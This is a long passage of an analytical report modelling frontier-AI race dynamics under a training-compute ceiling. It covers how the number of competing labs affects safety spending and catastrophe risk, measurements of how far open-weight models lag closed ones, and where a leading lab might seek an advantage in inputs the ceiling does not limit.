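The critical number of firms here is four. With two firms, each expects to gain from the race. Extra resources bring that gain sooner, which makes each firm's position more valuable and gives it less reason to sacrifice safety for a slightly better chance of winning. With eight firms, each expects to be worse off from the race, and extra resources bring that loss sooner, so each has more reason to try to win before a rival does, even with a less safe system.

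### Applying the critical number to a ceiling

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not model a fixed ceiling with falling hardware prices, so applying their model to that case is an inference. Part of their set-up fits well, though, because total spending barely changes as the field grows, which makes free entry close to dividing a fixed pool among more firms. The share of that pool spent on speed should therefore rise.

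The field could also pass the critical number. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm $5 billion, and that the $10 billion prize already allows for the chance of losing it. Each firm expects to lose $250 million to catastrophe whether or not it enters. With 25 contestants, each has expected winnings of $400 million, so success is still worth having. With 41, expected winnings fall to $244 million, and success has a negative expected value even before entry costs. On the central trend for hardware prices, the 41st contestant enters after about 3.7 years. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, the critical number would be 20 and the field would exceed it from the start. Nobody has measured these inputs for AI, so a forecaster can say that a growing field moves towards the critical number but can't say when it will get there.

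Under free entry, newcomers use up the savings from cheaper hardware, and each contestant still has only $200 million for everything besides its capped run, including safety. If a licensing rule kept the field at five, each contestant would save $171 million on its run after the tenfold price fall and could spend that on safety. This fits Dziuda's suggestion of limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

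A ceiling may also weaken the link between money and speed. Firms in the model can always spend more to go faster, but a contestant at the ceiling can do so only by spending on uncapped inputs, which may be less effective.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab usually knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability.

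A lab's hurdle is the reduction in danger that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. Suppose there are N equal labs. Delay costs a lab one month's discounting and some of its chance of winning the prize. In return, its own research becomes less dangerous. But the lab produces only one Nth of the industry's danger, so by slowing down alone it gets only one Nth of the reduction that all the labs could achieve together. The industry-wide reduction has to be N times the lab's private cost before the lab will wait:

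hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, discounting and the shared danger contribute 0.75% a month and competition for the prize contributes 7.5%. If one rule slowed every lab equally, none would fall behind the others, and the labs would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

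| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The hurdles measure cumulative hazard over the period, which is close to a probability only when it is small. Labs always reserve 5% of their compute for safety, so they can spend at most 95% on capability research. Gan finds that five labs choose that maximum. By the same formula, 25 labs would already be there too, so increasing the number to 45 could not make them race harder. On these assumptions, almost all the harm from extra competition comes from the first few rivals.

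### When individual labs slow down but total risk rises

The table assumes that the industry's total danger depends on how hard labs race, not on how many there are, so a newcomer reduces every other lab's share of the danger. Gan also considers the case in which each lab adds a fixed hazard. The danger that a lab takes into account then no longer shrinks as others join, but its chance of winning the prize still does. The prize therefore becomes a smaller part of what the lab stands to lose in a catastrophe.

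Individual labs may then slow down as the field grows. The formula for this case gives a hurdle of 8.3% with three labs, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, up to five labs, because the extra labs add more danger than the others remove by slowing down. If the formula still holds for 25 labs, the hurdle is only about 3.1%, but their combined risk of catastrophe exceeds 95%.

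Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the three labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that the prize is half of the industry's value with three labs, that their compute doubles every six months and that they keep their findings private, since publishing everything at once would remove the incentive to race. Gan also chose the 50% research share for three labs and set κ to produce it, so that share isn't a prediction.

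The results are sensitive to these choices. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, with κ unchanged, the labs spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%. Gan doesn't model a training-compute ceiling or falling hardware prices. The model is useful for working out whether a larger field increases or reduces haste and risk, but its percentages are not forecasts.

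### Are the entrants independent sources of danger?

If each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 22% with 25 developers and 36% with 45. To keep it at 22%, each of the 45 would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.56%. But if only the most advanced or most reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, the newcomers may add no risk.

That second possibility can even reverse the effect of competition. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a case in which the least restrained developer alone determines the danger. Risk is then highest with two developers, provided that no developer values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With more rivals, taking a little more risk is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it. In one of Polborn's numerical settings,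 the risk is 6.7% with two developers and 6.1% with three. However, these figures are for the safest equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for every developer to be as reckless as possible, because one that held back alone would lose ground without making anyone safer.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also assume that only the leader's level matters. If firms can see immediately when a rival stops, competition pushes the technology only up to a certain limit, and this argument extends to more than two firms. If firms take longer to detect a stop, competition can push the technology further. A field of 45 would probably be harder to watch than a field of five, so a larger field could be more dangerous even if the newcomers' own models were harmless.

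Newcomers that copy the leaders' methods may share their flaws, so their risks are not independent, but they can still do harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that similar technologies make premature release more likely. If one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face an established competitor. Firms may instead delay to learn from a rival's release, especially if their own tests are unreliable.

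To choose between these cases, a forecaster needs to know what the feared catastrophe is. If any model trained at the ceiling could escape its developer's control, any contestant could cause the catastrophe. If only the leader's model is capable enough to be dangerous, the number of contestants matters mainly through the pressure they put on the leader.

### Are they close enough to put pressure on the leader?

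A newcomer with no realistic chance of winning gives the leader little reason to hurry. In the earlier example with five established developers, each newcomer's chance of winning falls from 4% to 2.2% as the number of newcomers grows from 10 to 30. But their combined chance rises from 40% to 67%, so the established developers face more pressure. If the newcomers lacked the skills to use a capped run well, both combined figures would be much lower.

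Developers who are behind may take the most risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the risk of a setback if that participant won or tied. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also after their opponent had chosen it. Increasing the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

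The effect of the opponent's last choice was fairly consistent across the statistical models, but the effect of race position was barely significant in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other. Both results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers added after their planned tests found nothing. Each race had only two players, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about races with more.

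A large lead can make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe an equilibrium in which the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A ceiling could shorten such pauses by giving newcomers the same training compute. But even two equally advanced firms can both prefer to pause when the risk of disaster is high enough, though they both race when it is low.

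A forecaster should estimate how many months newcomers are behind the leader, not just count them. Newcomers that reach the compute ceiling but remain two years behind in algorithms may affect the leader less than one rival two months behind.

### Do hardware savings go to speed or safety?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model two identical developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Whether cheaper compute makes them safer depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If safety and performance each improve with the square root of the compute spent on them, doubling both amounts raises performance by 41%. Safety would also rise by 41% if it were no harder to achieve in a better model. If safety becomes harder in exact proportion to performance, safety does not improve. If the difficulty grows faster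 than performance, cheaper compute raises the risk of disaster.

Under a ceiling, developers may have more of the savings left for safety, but they can also spend that money on uncapped inputs that improve performance. Jensen and colleagues do not model entry, so their result applies most directly to a fixed set of developers. They find that making compute cheap enough for one developer alone can make disaster very unlikely, because that developer no longer has to cut safety to stay ahead. A general fall in hardware prices gives no developer that advantage. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of them, adds that safety can be especially poor when one developer is only slightly ahead, since the others may trade safety for a chance to catch up.

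The best evidence would be how developers change their budgets after chip prices fall, particularly the shares of research compute and staff they assign to safety. Their promises are weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to less cautious rivals, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

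Even a real increase in safety spending may reduce risk by less than expected. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, three competing labs raised their capability research from 50% to 75% by taking compute from customer services. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen to 4% if the labs had followed a common rule on research. A forecaster who sees safety budgets rise should also check whether developers are releasing new models faster.

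## Estimating how fast open weights catch up

The earlier counts of contestants are based on the winner keeping the whole $10 billion prize. They need correcting for the catch-up lag, because once an open-weight model is as good as the winner's, customers can run it for little more than the cost of compute.

### How analysts measure the lag

Most estimates are backward-looking. An analyst takes the best open-weight model, finds when a closed model first performed as well, and counts the time between the two dates. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter by scaling01, distinguishes this lag from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to match today's best closed model. The winner's income depends on the forward-looking gap, but nobody can observe it in advance, so a forecaster has to assume that the next lag will resemble the last few.

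Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the measured lag had grown to 93 days. That figure includes part of the wait for the next open release, so the catch-up lag for that level of capability is the original 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

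Epoch AI publishes an average lag that includes this waiting time. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it identified the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

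Government testers keep some of their test tasks secret. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both models on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025.

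Three narrower measures give similar values. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

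| Measure | Model or period in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release in November | 64 days |
| Artificial Analysis index | Amazon Ergo, at release in December | 175 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January to May | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Length of tasks | September | 4.4 months |
| US government, general tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | About 8 months |
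| US government, general tests | GLM-5.2, June | About 6 months |
| British government, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3, October | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September | About 7 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, which makes their models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. On a public set of school mathematics problems, it scored 99% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97%. On a private programming test, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

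The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest models at hacking. Longer tasks can widen the gap. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack.

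All these figures compare released models. Leading developers sometimes keep their best models private, so open models are further behind what those developers have internally. The lag between released models is the right measure when the prize is commercial, because customers can't buy a private model, but a government worried about a rival's military capabilities needs to know the lag behind private models too.

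Extrapolating a trend in the lag is risky. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line through one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, using a related index. Dborin had warned against relying on a single index, since the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer jumps ahead with a new kind of training, and the others work out how it did so and close the gap. A range of two to eight months covers most of the 2026 evidence, and the upper half suits forecasts about difficult, unfamiliar tasks.

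### Compute and know-how

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is therefore about 17 months behind on compute alone (ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 1.43 years).

Its models should be less than 17 months behind, because it can use better methods than the leader had then. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let k be the know-how lag, meaning how many years the follower's methods are behind. Compute grows at a rate g, and the results from each operation improve at a rate a. Then

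lag = (ln R + a × k) ÷ (g + a)

Fivefold growth gives g = ln 5 = 1.61. If better methods double the value of each operation every eight months, a = 1.04.

| | Equal know-how | Know-how six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, a tenth of the leader's compute | 10 months | 13 months |
| No ceiling, equal compute | 0 | 2.4 months |
| Ceiling, both train at it | 0 | 6 months |

Once both developers can afford the capped run, R is 1 and g is 0, so the compute part of the lag is zero and the whole lag equals k.

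Epoch AI measured four months, well below the ten months in the first row. Some open-weight developers evidently get more capability from each operation than the leaders do. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, while GPT-5 scored 150. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

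Followers save compute partly by training on the answers of closed models, which passes on some of the leader's abilities. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates that the practice can cut a follower's compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of skills. It mainly helps followers catch up with the leader rather than overtake it. It works less well for much smaller models, and a leader can limit it by keeping its best model private.

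Because of such savings, subtracting a compute part from today's lag doesn't give a usable value for k. Cases of imitation give a better estimate. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several developers followed within months. One of their models, DeepSeek-R1, was 130 days behind when it was released, by Raschka's measure. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. These cases suggest a know-how lag of four to seven months.

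Cheaper chips may not shorten the know-how lag much. A training-compute ceiling equalises labs' final runs but not the experiments that lead to them, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A ceiling can lengthen the lag in months without widening the gap in ability. Without a ceiling, a leader's compute and methods together improve 14-fold a year at the rates above, so a follower four months behind trails by a factor of 2.4. If only methods improve, the leader needs ten months to gain the same factor.

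The compute part would also take years to disappear. At current H100 rental prices, Kimi K2.5 would cost about $11 million to train, a seventeenth as much as the capped run. A developer that kept spending $11 million while performance per dollar improved by 49% a year would reach the ceiling in about seven years. If it also doubled its budget every year, it would get there in 2.6 years.

Developers can improve a model without a new pre-training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that every gain over GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, came from further training of the same base model. If a compute ceiling counted only pre-training, developers could build several such releases from one capped run.

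### The argument of "Meek Models"

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that cheap models will approach the quality of expensive ones even without a ceiling on training compute. They compare a leading model with a "meek" one by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Both start with a training budget of $1,000, but the leading model's budget grows 3.6-fold a year while the meek model's stays fixed. Both learn from the same kind of data and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

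The conclusion follows from diminishing returns. More compute can remove only part of the loss, because some text is unpredictable. The removable part shrinks roughly in proportion to C^−α, where C is effective compute, the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. The table uses an illustrative α of 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the removable part by 29%. It also assumes that chips become twice as good every two years and algorithms every eight months, so the meek model's effective compute grows fourfold a year.

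| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Meek model's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 81.2 | 67.0 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 47 times | 53.6 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 370,000 times | 12.5 | 1.8 | 10.7 |

The leader's compute advantage keeps growing, but the difference peaks after about three and a half years and then shrinks, because by then the leader has little loss left to remove.

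The weakest assumption for forecasting catch-up is that everyone has the same algorithms, because it sets the know-how lag to zero. The argument also treats small differences in loss as unimportant. Gundlach and his colleagues accept that this may fail in competitive settings, where a slight edge can decide who wins. They are unsure whether the argument holds when developers train on synthetic data or data chosen to suit the model being trained, which could teach skills beyond imitating people. Convergence on a benchmark can also mislead, because no model can score above 100%.

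The lag measurements don't show whether open models are catching up in quality. The quality gap can shrink while the lag stays at four months if the leader improves more slowly each year.

Under a compute ceiling, the argument applies mainly to developers that can't yet afford the largest permitted run. With α at 0.15, a run with a tenth of the permitted compute leaves 41% more removable loss than a run at the ceiling. Because the leader's compute can't grow, cheaper chips alone would close that gap in 5.8 years.

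### Who would pay for a capped run and give it away

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the income from selling access to the model, so it needs some other return.

Chip and cloud companies can recover the cost of entry by selling the computing that users of a free model need. At a gross margin of 75%, like Nvidia's, a chip seller would need $520 million of extra sales to cover the $390 million cost, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter. Amazon rents out computing capacity, so it has a similar incentive to release models such as Ergo, though its actual reasons may have been different.

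Governments may want a model that their own citizens, companies and agencies can use without depending on a foreign supplier. A government that never planned to sell the model gives up little by publishing it. The Swiss public consortium behind Apertus, for example, released the model's weights, training data and code. A state that trained a model for military advantage would have an incentive to keep it secret.

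Some firms can reduce a rival's profits by releasing a free model. Suppose the leader earns its $10 billion evenly over 24 months, or $417 million a month. A losing contestant has already paid for its training run, so if it could earn only $100 million by selling access, it would give up at most that much by publishing the model. The leader could lose more than four times as much for every month that the open model shortened its lead. The losing contestant would still need to gain something from the release, such as customers for its other products.

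Price differences in 2026 show how much pressure open models can put on closed ones. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 while ranking above it in a general text comparison. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive saying that use of open-weight models had surged because the leading closed models were too expensive. In one of AISI's long hacking tests, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

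A successful release may also impress investors. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Its open models were only one possible cause of that rise.

Cheaper chips strengthen all of these motives. After the tenfold fall in hardware prices, entry costs $219 million, and a chip seller with the same margin would need only $292 million of extra sales to recover it.

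### The effect on entry

If an open model ends the winner's income after six months instead of 24, the prize falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. With hardware prices already down tenfold, the smaller prize reduces the number of contestants from 45 to 11 and their total spending from $9.9 billion to $2.4 billion.

| Months until an open model matches the winner | Prize | Contestants, run at $190 million | Contestants, run at $19 million |
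|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.25 billion | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | $2.5 billion | 6 | 11 |
| 12 | $5 billion | 12 | 22 |
| 24 or more | $10 billion | 25 | 45 |

Halving the lag removes about half of the contestants at either hardware price. If the lag fell from 24 months to six while hardware became ten times cheaper, the field would shrink from 25 contestants to 11, because the shorter lag would reduce the field much more than the cheaper hardware would expand it. A forecaster who ignored open models could therefore get the direction of change wrong.

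An open model may not end all of the winner's income. The leader can release a better model before the open one arrives, and some customers will pay for even a small advantage. The leading Chinese firms earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do, even though Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Suppose half the prize comes from routine work, which customers move to the open model after six months, and half comes from difficult work that stays with the leader for all 24 months. The prize is then $6.25 billion, enough for 28 contestants after the fall in hardware prices. A winner that earned most of its income in the first few months would also lose less to the open model.

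The number of contestants also affects the lag. If most open models come from losing contestants, fewer contestants means fewer open models, which lengthens the lag and partly restores the prize. Chip sellers and governments don't need the prize, so their releases could keep the lag short even after most commercial contestants have left.

The number of contestants doesn't measure how many people can use a powerful model. Even if only eleven developers train at the ceiling, anyone with enough chips could run a model whose weights are released. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that its developer can't withdraw it. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A forecaster concerned with misuse should therefore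 count users separately from contestants.

### When everyone publishes everything

Gan analyses the extreme case in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. A lab that speeds up then moves every other lab forward by the same amount, so it gains no advantage in the contest for the prize. Its research also makes the shared frontier more dangerous. The lab therefore weighs the danger against the benefit of earlier success in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

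With three labs, each lab's hurdle for accepting another month of delay falls from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. Under Gan's illustrative assumptions, this lengthens the development period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases have a weaker effect. First, they arrive late, so the publisher keeps a head start. With Gan's value for how much speed matters, a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Second, labs keep some research private, which also gives them a reason to hurry. Third, foreign rivals, which Gan's model excludes, can read what domestic labs publish.

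Open weights also reveal less than Gan's ideal requires, because they do not fully show how the developer produced the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the training-data information that a standard definition of open source requires. Rivals can use and adapt such a model immediately, but they still need time to learn how to make a better one.

### What could lengthen the lag

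Developers can stop releasing their models' weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but the company later moved towards closed releases. It said it planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba has also shown signs of favouring closed models. Baidu did the opposite and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek-R1's success. Forecasters should therefore not assume that the developers releasing weights today will still do so in five years.

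Safety checks can delay the release of open weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks makes little difference to a six-month lag, but more dangerous models could need much longer checks. Leading developers can also lengthen the part of the lag that comes from know-how by keeping their methods secret or limiting access to their best models.

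Governments could restrict the publication of open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A new model isn't public before its release, so it might still need a licence, and even a quick approval would add some delay.

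Chinese policy matters so much because the best open-weight models are Chinese. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and American ones kept their current pace, the lag would nearly double. In the example, after the tenfold fall in hardware prices, the longer lag would raise the number of contestants from 5 to 11.

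## Finding where the leader will look for an advantage

Once rivals can afford a training run at the compute ceiling and open-weight models follow within months, the leader can stay ahead only through inputs the ceiling doesn't limit. How much it spends on them depends on how much an extra dollar raises its chance of winning and on how many rivals are trying to get ahead the same way.

### A contest with two inputs

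*Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) extends the lottery contest to two players who can compete in several ways at once. In its model the inputs multiply, so a player who puts nothing into one of them cannot win. If a contestant trains a run of x FLOP and spends y dollars on uncapped inputs, its weight in the lottery is x × y^b, and its chance of winning is that weight divided by the total weight of all contestants. The exponent b is an elasticity, so if b is 0.5, spending 1% more on uncapped inputs raises the weight by about 0.5%.

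When everyone trains at the ceiling, x is the same for all and cancels out. With n equal contestants, an extra dollar of y raises a contestant's expected winnings by bV(n − 1)/(n²y) dollars. Spending settles where this equals 1:

y = bV(n − 1)/n²

This is the basic lottery formula multiplied by b, and for two contestants it matches Arbatskaya and Mialon's result. The table uses the $10 billion prize and assumes b is 0.5, since nobody has measured b for AI.

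| Contestants | Uncapped spending by each | Total uncapped spending | Value of a 10% improvement | Value of breaking the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $800 million | $4.0 billion | $157 million | $8.0 billion |
| 25 | $192 million | $4.8 billion | $38 million | $9.6 billion |
| 45 | $109 million | $4.9 billion | $22 million | $9.8 billion |

A contestant with a 10% improvement has a weight 10% above everyone else's. The improvement is worth less when there are many contestants because it adds only about a tenth of a much smaller chance of winning. A contestant breaks the tie by finding an improvement large enough to make winning certain. With n contestants and a prize V, breaking the tie is worth V(1 − 1/n), the whole prize minus the share the contestant could already expect. This value grows with n because that share shrinks.

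Suppose a developer can fund a routine project that costs $30 million and gives a 10% improvement, or a long shot that costs $450 million and has a 5% chance of breaking the tie. With five contestants, the routine project is worth $157 million and the long shot $400 million, so only the routine project pays. With 45, those values change to $22 million and $489 million, so only the long shot pays.

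That comparison assumes that rivals have no long shots. If every contestant has a 5% chance of a breakthrough, and those who succeed share the prize, a breakthrough is worth $7.4 billion with five contestants but $4.0 billion with 45. The $450 million long shot then loses money on average in both cases. Breakthroughs still become more valuable relative to small improvements as the field grows, so a forecaster should expect a crowded field to put a larger share of its research money into long shots. Whether it also spends more dollars on them depends on how often rivals succeed.

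### What uncapped spending does to entry

Expected winnings now have to cover three costs, so contestants join as long as

V/n ≥ c + f + bV(n − 1)/n²

With b at 0.5, this supports 13 contestants instead of 25 when the capped run costs $190 million, and each spends $355 million on uncapped inputs. When the cost of the run falls to $19 million, it supports 23 contestants instead of 45, and each spends $208 million on those inputs. Total spending stays close to the value of the prize, at $9.7 billion before the price fall and $9.8 billion after.

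| Elasticity b | Contestants, run at $190 million | Contestants, run at $19 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |

If b is 1, a tenfold fall in the price of the training run makes room for only one more firm. This is again Sutton's second kind of industry, in which firms compete by outspending each other and their number stays small.

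The count of 23 comes from adding uncapped spending to the $200 million of other entry costs. If that $200 million already covers the researchers and experiments that decide the contest, the count returns to 45, because each of 45 contestants would choose to spend only $109 million, less than the $200 million they must pay anyway. The two counts are best read as a range.

A ceiling can also change how much unequal developers spend on inputs other than compute. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that a cap on one input raises total effort on the others if and only if it makes the contest more even. Suppose two developers are equal except that one pays half as much per chip. Without a ceiling, each spends $1.11 billion on uncapped inputs. A binding ceiling cancels the chip advantage and raises spending on those inputs to $1.25 billion each. If the developer with expensive chips had an equally large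 advantage in research, the ceiling would make the contest less even, and spending would fall from $1.25 billion to $1.11 billion each. The companies that lead today also have the most compute, so the first case seems closer to what would happen.

### Ten places to look

The table gives rough judgements on how quickly rivals could match an advantage in each uncapped input and which side cheaper chips would help. "Neither" often means that both sides benefit in proportion to their budgets.

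| Uncapped input | How soon rivals catch up | Whom cheaper chips favour |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 4 to 7 months | Followers |
| Data | Months, or longer for private records | Leader, slightly |
| Later training, if the rule omits it | A few months | Neither |
| More computation at use | At once, with enough chips | Neither |
| Many runs at the ceiling | At once, with enough money | Followers |
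| Automated research | Months if the leader sells its agents | Leader |
| Skilled staff | As fast as they can hire | Neither |
| Distribution | Years | Leader, slightly |
| Secrecy | It delays catching up on the other inputs | Neither |
| Lobbying | Depends on the politics | Neither |

### Algorithms that need scale and algorithms that do not

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At that rate, a developer needs only a tenth of the previous year's training compute to reach the same capability. The estimate includes gains from better data and post-training as well as better algorithms. One of its examples resembles development under a compute ceiling: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did years earlier but scores far higher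 on a general-knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the model size are both fixed.

The value of a head start depends on these rates. If a leader's methods are six months ahead, its capped run is equivalent to a run 1.3 times as large using the older methods if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, or 3.2 times as large if it improves tenfold. The rate used earlier to estimate the catch-up lag, a doubling every eight months, gives a factor of 1.7.

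Part of the disagreement comes from methods that help more as runs get larger. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without certain improvements, then extrapolated to the sizes developers were using by 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over an older design called the LSTM. Two changes made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better division of compute between model size and data. Both help more in larger runs. The other improvements they counted combine to a factor of only about 2.6.

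According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew within the experiments from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. But the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the extrapolation runs to 10^23, so the large totals depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data. A 10^26 run would use a thousand times more compute than the highest point of that extrapolation.

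If the trend does hold, a follower gets these gains by buying more compute until it reaches the ceiling, where nobody can get any more of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point about the past, arguing that the apparent improvement in algorithms would have been much smaller without growth in FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if compute is fixed, capabilities eventually stop improving however good the algorithms get.

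The same work offers a more optimistic reading. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a ceiling, they would have reason to seek methods that get more out of a run of fixed size, and the historical record is weak evidence of how many such methods exist. Comparing how much capabilities improve over time at several fixed compute budgets would help, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves that measurement for future work.

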